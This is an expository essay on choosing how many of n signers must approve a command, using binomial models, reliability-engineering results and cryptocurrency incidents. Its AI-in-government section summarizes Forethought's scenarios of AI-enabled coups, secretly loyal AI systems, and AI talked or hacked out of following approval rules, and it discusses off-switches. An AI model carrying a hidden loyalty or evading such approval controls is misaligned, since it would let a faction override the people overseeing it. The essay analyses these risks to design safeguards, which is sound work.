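# Probability models for choosing how many of n signers must approve a command

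## What can go wrong when m of n people must approve a command?

Under an m-of-n rule, a command takes effect only when at least m of n designated people, called signers, approve it. The number m is the threshold, and any set of at least m signers is a quorum. People use such rules where one person's approval seems too little protection. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) gives the example of a nuclear submarine on which both the captain and the first officer might have to authorize a launch (a 2-of-2 rule), and notes that several companies sell Bitcoin storage that uses a 2-of-3 rule.

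The mathematics of enforcing a threshold goes back to 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret*, discussed eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead splits a secret number, such as the key that signs a company's bank checks, into n pieces so that any m pieces recover it and m − 1 pieces give no information about it. For a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each signer holds one point on the line. Any two signers can work out the line and find the secret, but one signer's point is compatible with every possible crossing.

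With three signers and a threshold of two, an attacker must win over two signers to push through a command that should not be given. If one signer dies, the other two can still approve a lawful command. With a threshold of one, a single corrupt signer can do damage, but a lawful command fails only if all three signers are unavailable. With a threshold of three, an attacker must win over every signer, but one death prevents any command from being approved.

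An m-of-n rule can fail in two ways. In a wrongful authorization, someone captures m signers and uses their approvals to give a command that should not be given. In a lockout, a lawful command fails because at least n − m + 1 signers cannot or will not approve it in time. Since m and n − m + 1 add up to n + 1, raising m by one for a fixed n means an attacker must capture one more signer, but it also reduces by one the number of missing signers that causes a lockout. Ray and Saraswathi illustrate the extremes with five keys: under 1-of-5 a thief needs only one key, and under 5-of-5 the owner loses his money if he loses any key.

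Adding signers can ease the trade-off. Defeating a 3-of-5 rule takes three captures or three absences, while defeating a 2-of-3 rule takes two of either. Shamir favored n = 2m − 1, which makes these two numbers equal, but he also noted that a designer can choose m and n to give a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block. He warned that giving every member a veto could paralyze a group whose members distrust one another.

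### How a signer fails

A captured signer is one who approves a wrongful command because of coercion, collusion, bribery or deception. A coerced signer gives in to a threat, a colluding signer wants the command to succeed, a bribed signer sells the approval and may not care about the command, and a deceived signer thinks the approval is for something else. Each needs different safeguards, since a bodyguard may help against threats but not against a forged document. But all four affect the count of approvals in the same way, by adding one that should not be there.

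A signer is unavailable if she is dead, detained, cut off or too slow to answer, which leaves one fewer person to approve a command. A faction can cause this deliberately by jailing a signer. If it forces her to approve its own command, it has captured her.

The best-documented failures come from cryptography and cryptocurrency, where m-of-n rules are routine and losses are public. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) describes a theft from Ronin, a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals then needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. An attacker gained control of four validators run by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game. The fifth signature came from a validator run by a separate organization, Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody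 revoked the permission. The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, and the theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw money. Fortune (2022) also reported that the attacker used four Sky Mavis validators and one other. Ronin attributed the attack to social engineering, meaning the deception of people, but the attacker ended up with stolen keys, which count toward the threshold just as approvals from a signer under the attacker's control would.

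Ronin said it had required only five of nine validators to approve a transaction because some of them lagged behind the network, and a higher threshold would have risked holding up legitimate transactions. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight, so two lagging validators would be enough to stop every withdrawal.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research had the opposite accident in 2025. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, recounts that the association elected its officers with software that kept the votes encrypted until three trustees had each supplied a share of the key. One trustee permanently lost his share, so nobody could read the result. He was still willing to help and easy to reach, but a 3-of-3 rule fails if any share is missing. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had considered collusion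 between trustees a much greater risk than locking themselves out. They reran the election with a threshold of two, so two trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third.

Each organization understandably changed its threshold to guard against the kind of failure it had just suffered. But a single accident is weak evidence of how often either kind of failure happens, and each change made the other kind more likely.

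The case closest to what a government would have to fear is one in which attackers deceive the signers. In February 2025 thieves stole $1.46 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to approve each transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that the attackers altered the code of the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. The page deceived all of the signers by displaying a routine transfer between wallets while their hardware devices received a different instruction, which they approved without checking the full details on the devices.

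### Why the question arises for AI systems in government

Governments have managed without formal approval rules for most commands partly because commands need people's cooperation. An officer who wants to use troops against a parliament needs other officers to relay the order and soldiers to carry it out, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that dependence spreads power. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need those people's cooperation, and developers could build the systems to obey one person. The whole army would not have to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

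Forethought expects strong pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the military, and does not claim that they will be blindly obedient by default. But it worries that this pressure will fail. A head of state often has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces and can use it to demand obedience from AI systems. Designers may find it hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what the law requires. A war could cut testing short. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders.

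Forethought proposes two designs to prevent any individual from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. The first keeps the human chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general still has to go through subordinates. The second lets large groups of weapons act together, but only on orders that several people have approved, and possibly with a court that can veto unlawful orders. Larger changes of objective need more approvals, so this amounts to an m-of-n rule in which m rises with the size of the change. Forethought also suggests that, unless several people have approved, AI models might refuse to help with sensitive AI research that could be used to plant hidden loyalties in later systems. It calls its rules preliminary and suggests no values for m or n.

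A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, proposes "multi-party authorization schemes" for autonomous weapons, along with limits on the force that one human can command and on where the weapons will operate. In the United States, it says, only a Defense Department directive governs such weapons, and officials could rescind it at any point. The article restates the argument about soldiers and bureaucrats who refuse or delay unlawful orders, using the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 as its example. It also acknowledges that some of these rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition as well as domestic plots. Requiring several approvals can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, when a weapon has to wait for a signer nobody can reach.

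An m-of-n rule would restore only part of the old check, which came from soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Thousands of soldiers can refuse at many different moments, some after seeing what the order involves in practice. A handful of signers decide beforehand, probably from a screen, and an attacker who knows their names knows whom to capture. However, a legislature can set m and n, and can base that choice on a calculation, while nobody can set the number of soldiers who will refuse an order.

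### What a threshold model takes in and gives out

A threshold model needs five inputs. The first is n, the number of signers. The second is p, the probability that a given signer is captured when someone attempts a wrongful command. The third is q, the probability that a given signer is unavailable when a lawful command needs approval. The fourth is R, the expected harm from wrongful attempts (how often they occur times the damage if one succeeds) divided by the expected harm from blocked lawful commands (how often lawful commands arise times the damage if one fails). The fifth is dependence, the degree to which signers tend to fail together. The simplest models assume independence, so one signer's capture or absence doesn't change the probability of another's.

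R combines how often each kind of error could happen with how much harm it would do. Suppose someone attempts a wrongful command once every ten years, and success would do 1,000 units of harm. Lawful commands arise ten times a year, and blocking one does 10 units of harm. Letting every wrongful command through would do an expected 100 units of harm a year, and so would blocking every lawful one. R is therefore 1, because wrongful attempts are 100 times rarer than lawful commands, but a successful one does 100 times as much harm as a blocked lawful command.

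The model uses these inputs to calculate the probability of wrongful authorization and the probability of lockout for each possible threshold m. It then selects the m that minimizes the sum of the probability of lockout and R times the probability of wrongful authorization.

Ray and Saraswathi's model for Bitcoin has a similar outline. The owner of coins worth V chooses a threshold to minimize the expected loss. If the owner cannot muster enough signatures, the loss is V, whether or not a thief gets the coins. If the owner and the thief can both muster enough, the model treats the outcome as a coin toss and counts half of V. Both failures are measured in the same coins, so the model doesn't need a ratio to weigh one against the other. A government does need one, because an unlawful attack on its own citizens and a delayed order to a supply convoy have no common price, and somebody has to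 decide how to compare them numerically. The model also uses only the fraction m/n, so it treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent. Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge that the two may differ in practice, and they certainly differ for an attacker, who has to capture two people in one case and four in the other. The letters also have different meanings, since their p is the chance that the owner has enough signatures and their q is the chance that the attacker does. Both describe a whole set of signatures, not an individual signer.

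A single example makes the models easier to compare. Seven officials are the signers for commands to a government AI system, so n = 7. When someone attempts a wrongful command, each official has a 5% chance of being captured (p = 5%). When a lawful command needs approval, each has a 10% chance of being unavailable (q = 10%). These are round figures for the sake of the arithmetic, with no survey of real officials behind them. The choice of threshold runs from one to seven:

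| Threshold m | Captured signers needed for a wrongful authorization | Unavailable signers needed for a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

On average, 0.35 of the seven signers are captured in a wrongful attempt (7 × 5%) and 0.7 are unavailable for a lawful command (7 × 10%). These averages aren't enough to choose the threshold, which depends on how often several signers fail on the same occasion. If signers fail independently, the binomial formula gives that frequency. If they tend to fail together, the chance of many failures at once can be far higher, even though the averages are the same.

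Even with good inputs, the calculation leaves out how well the signers judge. An official who honestly considers an unlawful order and concludes that it is lawful is neither captured nor unavailable, so p does not cover the mistake. A signer who approves every command without reading it is a worse case. One could count that habit as a form of capture, since anyone can deceive such a signer, but then 5% is much too low a figure for that person. The models also assume that commands are already sorted into lawful and wrongful. In the constitutional crisis that Forethought describes, authorities disagree about the law, and the signers may be unable to agree on which kind of command they have received.

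Threshold models also omit whether the system enforces the rule. They assume that a command with m − 1 approvals does nothing. Shamir's mathematics guarantees something like this for a secret key, but not for a machine that can act without the key. If an AI system has only learned the approval rule in training, someone may be able to talk it out of following the rule, and Forethought wrote in 2025 that making AI systems robust against such attacks was still fundamentally difficult. Hackers could also take control of the system directly, and a system built with a secret loyalty could obey its hidden master without anyone else's approval. Forethought wants an emergency off-switch to be hard-coded, so that it does not rely on a neural network having learned the right behavior. The same reasoning applies to counting approvals.

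If an attacker has a 1% chance of bypassing the approval rule, the probability that a wrongful command takes effect is at least 1% at every threshold in the table, including 7-of-7.

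## Which threshold is best if signers fail independently?

If nobody can bypass the approval rule and signers fail independently, the binomial formula gives the exact probabilities of wrongful authorization and lockout. For the seven officials with a threshold of three, the probability that an attacker captures three particular officials and fails with the other four is 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.0102%. There are 35 ways to pick three officials out of seven, so the probability of exactly three captures is about 0.356%. A wrongful command also takes effect if the attacker captures four or more. The probability is about 0.0188% for exactly four captures, 0.0006% for exactly five, and almost zero for six or seven. The total probability of wrongful authorization under 3-of-7 is therefore about 0.376%.

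In general, the probability of exactly k captures is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k signers out of n. The same expression with q in place of p gives the probability that exactly k signers are unavailable. A threshold of three locks out a lawful command only if five or more officials are unavailable, which has a probability of 0.018%.

The table repeats the calculation for every threshold. Its last two columns give the total expected harm, R times wrongful authorization plus lockout, scaled so that blocking every lawful command counts as 100.

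| Threshold m | Wrongful authorization | Lockout | Total harm if R = 10 | Total harm if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 0.00001% | 302 | 30,166 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.0006% | 44.4 | 4,438 |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.018% | 3.77 | 376 |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.27% | 0.47 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 2.6% | 2.58 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 15.0% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 0.00000008% | 52.2% | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The best threshold is four if R is 10 and five if R is 1,000. Unanimity is a bad choice in both cases, because if each of the seven officials is absent a tenth of the time, all seven are present less than half the time.

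### A formula for the best threshold

One can find the best m without filling in a table. Raising the threshold from m to m + 1 changes the outcome in only two situations. If an attacker has captured exactly m signers, the wrongful command would have passed before and now fails. If exactly m signers are available, the lawful command would have passed before and now fails too. So the higher threshold pays as long as

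R × P(exactly m captured) > P(exactly m available).

For the seven officials, raising the threshold from three to four lowers the probability of wrongful authorization by 0.356 percentage points and raises the probability of lockout by 0.255 points, which is worthwhile whenever R is above 0.72. Raising it from four to five lowers the probability of wrongful authorization by only 0.0188 points and raises that of lockout by 2.30 points, so it is worthwhile only if R is above 122.

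The number of ways to choose m signers out of n appears on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. That leaves

R × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m) > (1 − q)^m × q^(n − m).

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in m shows that the higher threshold pays as long as m is below

K = [ln R + n ln((1 − p)/q)] / [ln((1 − p)/q) + ln((1 − q)/p)].

The best threshold is K rounded up to a whole number. If K is already a whole number, K and K + 1 are equally good. In *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, Sah (1990) derived this result for machines whose parts can fail in two ways, and proved that the table never has a second, separate minimum.

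For the seven officials, (1 − p)/q is 9.5 and (1 − q)/p is 18. With R = 10, K is 18.06 / 5.14 = 3.51, so the best threshold is four. With R = 1,000, K is 22.67 / 5.14 = 4.41, so the best threshold is five.

The numbers 18 and 9.5 are likelihood ratios. A signer approves a lawful command with probability 90% and a wrongful one with probability 5%, so each approval is 18 times as likely if the command is lawful. Each missing approval is 9.5 times as likely if the command is wrongful (95% against 10%). Four approvals and three missing approvals are therefore 18⁴ / 9.5³, or about 122, times as likely if the command is lawful. The system should act on that pattern if R is below 122, meaning that wrongful commands are less than 122 times as harmful in expectation. With three approvals and four missing, the ratio is only 0.72.

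The formula requires 1 − q to be greater than p, meaning that a signer must be more likely to approve a lawful command than a wrongful one. If that fails, approvals are evidence against a command, and Sah shows that the only sensible choices are to require everyone's approval or nobody's. One of these extremes can be best even when the condition holds. For the seven officials, unanimity is best once R exceeds about 3.6 million.

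### How much the cost ratio matters

Officials will find R the hardest input to agree on, but the formula contains only its logarithm. In the seven-signer example, a tenfold change in R moves K by ln 10 / 5.14, or 0.45, less than half a signer. Four is the best threshold for any R from 0.72 to 122, and five is best from 122 to about 20,900. The upper end of each range is 171 times the lower end, because 18 × 9.5 = 171.

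The earlier illustration, with a wrongful attempt once a decade, had an R of 1. Someone who thought a successful wrongful command would do 100 times as much damage as assumed there would still choose a threshold of four. Two people whose estimates differ by much less may choose different thresholds if their estimates fall on opposite sides of a boundary, but the choice hardly matters there because both thresholds lead to nearly equal harm.

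A large error in R is a different matter. If officials believe R is 10 and it is really 1,000, they choose four instead of five, and the expected harm is 19.6 units instead of 3.2. The answer moves by only one signer, but one signer is a large step when there are seven. (Errors in p and q raise problems of their own, since people will have to guess those too.)

A 1% chance that an attacker bypasses the rule has little effect on the choice of threshold. The rule then protects against only the other 99% of wrongful attempts, so the benefit of a higher threshold shrinks by 1%, as though R were 9.9 instead of 10. The bypass adds a lot of harm, about 10 units if R is 10, but the amount is almost the same at every threshold, so the way to reduce it is to fix the bypass rather than change m.

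### From relays to committees

Engineers studied this problem in relay circuits decades before anyone applied it to digital signatures. A relay is an electrically operated switch. It can fail to close, which blocks a current that should flow, or fail to open, which lets through a current that should stop. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that combining enough relays in the right way makes a circuit more reliable than its parts. An unavailable signer is like a relay that fails to close, and a captured signer is like one that fails to open.

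Early designs often used majority voting among identical parts, which suits parts that fail equally often in either direction. Digital modules often fail more in one direction, and some engineers deliberately built circuits that almost always did. *Reliability in Digital Systems with Asymmetrical Failure Modes*, a NASA-supported report by Meisel and Schaeffer from the late 1960s, considers n identical modules, each of which could get stuck at 0 or stuck at 1. A k-out-of-n voter, as engineers call an m-of-n rule, outputs 1 when at least k modules do. It fails if k or more modules are stuck at 1, or if n − k + 1 or more are stuck at 0. Meisel and Schaeffer charted the best k for three, four and five modules and found that a simple majority was not always best. If modules could only get stuck at 1, for example, requiring all of them to output 1 would be safest.

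Meisel and Schaeffer counted both kinds of system failure as equally bad, which corresponds to R = 1. So did Ben-Dov, who analyzed the best k in 1980 for a system that is equally likely to need to close or to open and loses the same amount either way. In 1988 Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz allowed the two situations to differ in frequency and in the loss from a failure. They had human organizations in mind as well as circuits. A committee that accepts a project when at least k members favor it can reject good projects or accept bad ones, and these mistakes need not cause equal losses.

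Sah and Stiglitz did not have the formula for K. According to Sah, they had a condition that the best k must satisfy, and they studied it by treating k as a continuous number and replacing the slopes of the binomial distribution with those of a normal curve. In this way they obtained several results that Sah later proved exactly. In the terms used here, the results on when the best threshold lies above or below half are:

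- If R is greater than 1 and signers are no more likely to be unavailable than captured (q ≤ p), the best m is greater than n/2.
- If R is less than 1 and signers are at least as likely to be unavailable as captured (q ≥ p), the best m is less than n/2 + 1.
- If R = 1 and p = q, the best m is (n + 1)/2 when n is odd. When n is even, n/2 and n/2 + 1 are equally good.

These results do not settle the seven-signer example when R is greater than 1. Wrongful authorization is then the worse failure, which favors a high threshold, but absence is twice as likely as capture, which favors a low one. The two effects balance when R is about 9.4, where K is exactly half of seven.

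They also find that if capture and absence are equally likely and R is greater than 1, K rises as signers become less reliable. With seven signers and R = 10, the best threshold is four when p = q = 5% and five when p = q = 10%. Approvals from less reliable signers are weaker evidence, so it takes more of them to justify the risk of a costly mistake.

### Better safeguards can call for a lower threshold

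Protecting signers from capture lowers the best threshold. If bodyguards and better authentication cut p from 5% to 1%, with q still 10% and R still 10, K falls from 3.51 to 2.70 and the best threshold falls from four to three. Expected harm would be 0.27 units with 4-of-7, nearly all of it from lockout, and 0.05 with 3-of-7. Sah proved that when R is at least 1, an increase in the chance of capture never lowers the best threshold. Better availability raises the best threshold. If p stays at 5% and q falls from 10% to 1%, K rises to 4.53 and the best threshold is five.

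Ray and Saraswathi reach the opposite conclusion about capture. In their Bitcoin model, better security and better usability both lead to a higher threshold. The difference arises because they assume a curve for the attacker's chance of success rather than calculating it from the chance of stealing each key. On this curve, the attacker always succeeds at a threshold of zero and succeeds less often as the threshold rises. Better security means a curve that falls faster, so by assumption it makes each increase in the threshold more useful. They chose the curves partly for their neat solution, and they leave a more detailed model to future research. The binomial model is the better guide for seven people whom an attacker must capture one by one, and under it an organization can use an improvement in security to lower its threshold.

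Designers may also be able to trade p against q. *Optimal threshold for the k-out-of-n monitor with dual failure modes* (Sibuya and Suzuki, 2001) studies an alarm that sounds when at least k of n sensors trip. The designer chooses both k and the sensitivity of each sensor, and both affect false and missed alarms. For signers, the equivalent of sensitivity is how much proof each one must see, or give, before an approval counts. Suppose that requiring approval in person halves p to 2.5% but doubles q to 20%. With R = 10, the best threshold drops to three, and the total harm is 0.97 units, about twice the original 0.47. If officials left the threshold at four, the harm would be 3.3 units. A stricter procedure can thus make the system worse even if it makes each signer harder to capture.

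### What more signers buy

Adding a signer without changing m makes lockout rarer and wrongful authorization more common. The new signer matters only when exactly m − 1 of the others approve. In that case, the new signer's approval authorizes the command, whether it is lawful or wrongful. The table compares several rules for signers with p = 5% and q = 10%.

| Rule | Wrongful authorization | Lockout | Total harm if R = 10 |
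|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 8.18 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.27% | 0.47 |
| 4-of-8 | 0.037% | 0.043% | 0.41 |
| 4-of-9 | 0.064% | 0.006% | 0.65 |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.089% | 0.12 |

With the threshold fixed at four, adding an eighth signer slightly reduces the expected harm, but adding a ninth increases it. Each threshold has a best number of signers, which *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) derives for systems whose parts fail open or closed. Sah shows that removing a signer without changing the threshold reduces the expected harm exactly when raising the threshold by one, with that signer still present, would reduce it. The best threshold for nine signers is five, so a 4-of-9 rule would improve with either one fewer signer or one more required approval. Requiring another approval is much better here, since 5-of-9 has about a quarter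 of the expected harm of 4-of-7.

Sometimes an extra signer adds expense without reducing total harm, whatever the threshold. If p and q are both 5% and R is 1, the best rule for seven signers is 4-of-7. With eight signers, the best rules are 4-of-8 and 5-of-8, which both have exactly the same total harm as 4-of-7.

Raising n and m together is usually better. The 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 rules, which Ray and Saraswathi treat as equivalent, are far apart in the binomial model. For signers with p = 5% and q = 10%, the probabilities are:

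| Rule | Wrongful authorization | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.009% | 1.6% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.0001% | 0.83% |

Doubling the group from three to six cuts wrongful authorization by a factor of 84 and lockout by almost half. In a large group, close to 5% of signers will be captured and close to 90% will be available. Any threshold between those shares, such as two thirds, therefore separates lawful commands from wrongful ones more reliably as the group grows. A threshold of 95% would not, because large groups would almost never reach it.

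The best fraction also changes with the size of the group. Each new signer adds the same amount to K, 0.44 in this example, while R contributes a fixed amount. Sah and Stiglitz found that the amount per signer is below one half when absence is more likely than capture, and above one half when capture is more likely. With R = 10, the best rule is 4-of-7 (57%), 10-of-21 (48%) or 45-of-101 (45%). For groups of a hundred or more, it is reasonable to think in fractions and nearly ignore R. R matters more in a group of seven because it can move the best threshold by one signer or more, and each signer is 14% of the group.

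### When signers differ

So far every signer has had the same p and q. Real officials will differ, so a rule that only counts approvals may no longer be the best. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, a paper in *Operations Research* that treats relay circuits and juries as the same problem, gives conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule beats every other arrangement.

Identical, independent signers meet those conditions because only the number of approvals is then informative. If independent signers are not identical, the best rule gives each one a weight of ln((1 − q)/p) + ln((1 − p)/q), using that signer's own probabilities. An ordinary official in the example has a weight of 5.14. One who is a fifth as likely to be captured (p = 1%) has a weight of 6.79, so her approval counts as much as 1.3 ordinary ones.

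Such weights make less difference than one might expect. Suppose one of the seven officials is hardened and R is 10. The weights then give the old 4-of-7 rule, under which any four officials can authorize a command and no three can. If R is 1, the best rule is any four officials, or any three that include the hardened one. A legislature might reasonably keep the plain count, which is easier to explain and doesn't require anyone to announce which officials are easy to capture.

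### Does the formula help in practice?

No record of attempts to capture government signers is large enough to test the formula. The nearest test uses AI models that approve or reject proposals. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four kinds of question, such as whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. Every question had a known answer, so they could tell which votes were wrong. Approving a bad proposal corresponds to capture, and rejecting a good one corresponds to absence. Li and Hai used half of the questions to estimate how often each model made each kind of mistake, chose thresholds from those estimates, and tested the thresholds on the other half. They repeated this for five values of the cost ratio, from 0.25 to 4.

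On a scale where rejecting everything scores 100, simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Setting thresholds based on the costs, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also including the measured correlations between models reduced it to 50.77. The independent model therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement, even though its assumption was false.

That is encouraging about the cost calculation, but the seven-signer example depends much more on independence. Li and Hai's models made mistakes often, and their cost ratios were modest, so ordinary errors decided the results. The case for 4-of-7 depends on a rare coincidence, in which an attacker captures four officials in only about one attempt in 5,200. At one attempt per decade, that means one success in 52,000 years. If a single event, such as a forged message that fools everyone, captured four officials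 at once in one attempt in a thousand, wrongful authorization would be about six times as likely.

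## What changes when a captured signer also blocks lawful commands?

In the binomial calculation, a captured signer can only add an approval to a wrongful command. But an official who has joined the plotters can also refuse to approve lawful commands, and plotters who have locked her up and kept her security token can withhold her approval. One capture then makes a wrongful command more likely to be approved and a lawful one less likely. Ray and Saraswathi leave this case out because they assume that the owner's chance of having enough signatures is independent of the thief's.

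*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) includes this case. Eyal studied how many keys the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet should keep and which combinations of them should unlock it. He puts each key in one of four states, depending on who can use it. The last three columns of the table give the equivalent states for signers.

| State of the key | Who can use it | Equivalent signer | Approves a lawful command? | Approves a wrongful command? |
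|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Owner only | Sound | Yes | No |
| Lost | Nobody | Unreachable | No | No |
| Leaked | Owner and attacker | Coerced | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | Attacker only | Turned | No | Yes |

A "coerced" signer here is any captured signer who would still approve a lawful command, including one the plotters have bribed or deceived. The Bybit signers were coerced in this sense, since the doctored web page did not stop them from approving genuine transfers.

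Two probabilities per key are not enough to describe the four states. Eyal points out that loss and leakage could each have a probability of 2% while theft had a probability of either zero or 1%.

### When a rule succeeds

Eyal counts a wallet as successful only if the owner has enough keys to unlock it and the attacker does not, so the wallet fails even when both have enough. They would then bid against each other for priority on the blockchain, and the attacker could offer nearly the whole contents of the wallet in fees and still profit. Ray and Saraswathi treat the same situation as a coin toss. For a government, the equivalent is an AI system that receives properly approved orders from two rival groups, and Eyal's stricter view seems right there.

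Under an m-of-n rule, success requires two things:

- coerced signers + turned signers ≤ m − 1
- unreachable signers + turned signers ≤ n − m

A turned signer counts both toward the signers who could approve a wrongful command and toward those who could block a lawful one. With 4-of-7, each total can be at most three. Shamir noted that such a scheme survives the destruction of three pieces of the key even if an opponent also sees three of the remaining four. It is much less robust against theft, because three turned signers reach both limits at once. One more coerced signer then lets the wrongful command through, and one more unreachable signer blocks the lawful one.

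### The seven officials again

Suppose the 5% chance of capture in the seven-signer example consists of a 3% chance of being coerced and a 2% chance of being turned. The chance of being unreachable is still 10%, so each official has an 85% chance of being sound. The chance that an official approves a wrongful command stays at 5%, but the chance that an official doesn't approve a lawful one rises from 10% to 12%.

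With a threshold of four, the probability that exactly four officials withhold approval is 35 × 0.12⁴ × 0.88³, or 0.495%. The probability that five or more do so is 0.042%. The probability of lockout is therefore 0.54%, about double the original 0.27%. The table also shows the extreme case in which every captured official is turned.

| Threshold m | Lockout, none turned | Lockout, 2% turned | Lockout, all 5% turned | Total harm if R = 10, 2% turned |
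|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018% | 0.042% | 0.12% | 3.80 |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.54% | 1.2% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 4.17 |
| 6 | 15.0% | 20.1% | 28.3% | 20.1 |
| 7 | 52.2% | 59.1% | 67.9% | 59.1 |

If R is 10, four is still the best threshold, though the expected harm rises from 0.47 to 0.73. If R is 1, the best threshold falls from four to three, with 0.42 units of expected harm against 0.56 for four. A worse kind of capture can call for a lower threshold because a higher one makes blocking easier. Plotters who turn an official gain no more power to issue a command than if they had coerced her, but they do gain the power to block.

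The doubling probably overstates the effect on routine business. The 5% applies only when someone attempts a wrongful command, and most lawful commands come up at other times. If plotters had turned officials during only a tenth of the year, average lockout would be 0.30%. A turned official might also approve ordinary commands to avoid suspicion. But some lawful commands matter most during a plot, such as an order recalling weapons that the plotters have sent out. The 0.54% figure applies to those, and a legislature could reasonably give them a separate R and a lower threshold than commands to use force.

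### Looking beyond m-of-n rules

Eyal considered every rule under which an extra key never hurts its holder, not only rules that require a fixed number of keys. Such a rule is a list of quorums, for example "the first two keys together, or the third alone". For each rule, he added up the probabilities of all combinations of key states in which the rule succeeds.

There are 4 such rules for two keys, 18 for three and 7,579 for five, the largest case in which he could check every rule. For seven keys there are about 2.4 trillion. For larger wallets he used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the better rules and makes random changes to them. Its results were close to the true optimum wherever he could compare the two, but this kind of search cannot prove that no better rule exists.

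With two keys, it is sometimes best to use only one. Let S be the probability that a key is safe. A single key succeeds with probability S. Requiring both keys succeeds if both are safe, or if one is safe and the other leaked, which has probability S² + 2S × leak. Dividing by S shows that requiring both keys beats using one only if S + 2 × leak is greater than 1. Since S is 1 − loss − leak − theft, this means the leak probability must exceed the loss probability by more than the theft probability. By the same argument, accepting either key beats using one only if the loss probability exceeds the leak probability by more than the theft probability. If the gap between the loss and leak probabilities is smaller than the theft probability, one key is best.

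For instance, if a key has a 4% chance of being lost, a 3% chance of being leaked and a 2% chance of being stolen, a single key fails 9% of the time. Accepting either of two keys fails 9.9% of the time, and requiring both fails 11.7% of the time. The officials in the seven-signer example are outside this range because they are unreachable much more often than they are coerced. If there were only two of them and both kinds of failure were equally bad, the best rule would be to accept either one's approval.

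With three keys, the 2-of-3 rule that many wallets use is best across a wide range of small fault probabilities, as long as loss and leakage are about equally likely. If theft is impossible, the best rule always treats the keys alike. If the probability of theft is as high as 8%, asymmetric rules are best in part of the range, but 2-of-3 is still best where the other faults are rare.

Without theft, the best rule for four keys is usually 2-of-4 if loss is more likely than leakage and 3-of-4 if leakage is more likely. When the probability of theft is 1% or 2%, and loss and leakage are similar and both below 1%, the best rule is asymmetric even though the keys are identical. One particular key can approve a command with any other key, while the remaining three can do so only together. This is equivalent to giving one signer two votes and the others one each, with three votes needed. Shamir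 described such a scheme in 1979. A company's president holds three pieces of the key, each vice-president two and each executive one, so a check can be signed by the president alone, any two signers including a vice-president, or any three executives.

The asymmetric rule has exactly the same failure probability as 2-of-3 with the fourth key discarded, because both rules have three quorums of two keys, any two of those quorums share one key, and both rules accept every group of three. If loss and leakage each have a probability of 0.5% and theft has a probability of 1%, both rules fail 0.104% of the time, compared with 0.133% for 2-of-4 or 3-of-4. Eyal's search correctly found that asymmetry beats both of those rules, but a designer could get the same protection by dropping one signer and using 2-of-3.

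Even that advantage comes from counting a scenario once when the owner is locked out and the thief also gets in. This makes sense for a wallet, which can only be emptied once, but a government that blocks a lawful command and carries out a wrongful one suffers two separate harms. If it adds them up, the earlier result for identical, independent signers still holds, and no rule beats a plain count.

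### Why the eighth signer adds nothing

Eyal found that the best wallet's failure probability falls roughly exponentially as the number of keys grows. If theft is the only fault, however, adding a key to an odd number of keys brings no improvement. (One sentence in the body of the paper has odd and even the wrong way round, but the introduction and the arithmetic agree.)

Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of being turned and no other fault. With 4-of-7, three turned signers do no harm, because they are one approval short and the four sound signers can still approve lawful commands. Four turned signers can both issue commands and block lawful ones. With eight signers, four turned signers are still enough to cause a failure, since they can issue a command if the threshold is four and block one if it is five. Adding the eighth signer therefore roughly doubles the chance of failure, because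 there is one more person who might be turned and the number needed is still four. With nine signers and a threshold of five, it takes five turned signers to issue a command or block one.

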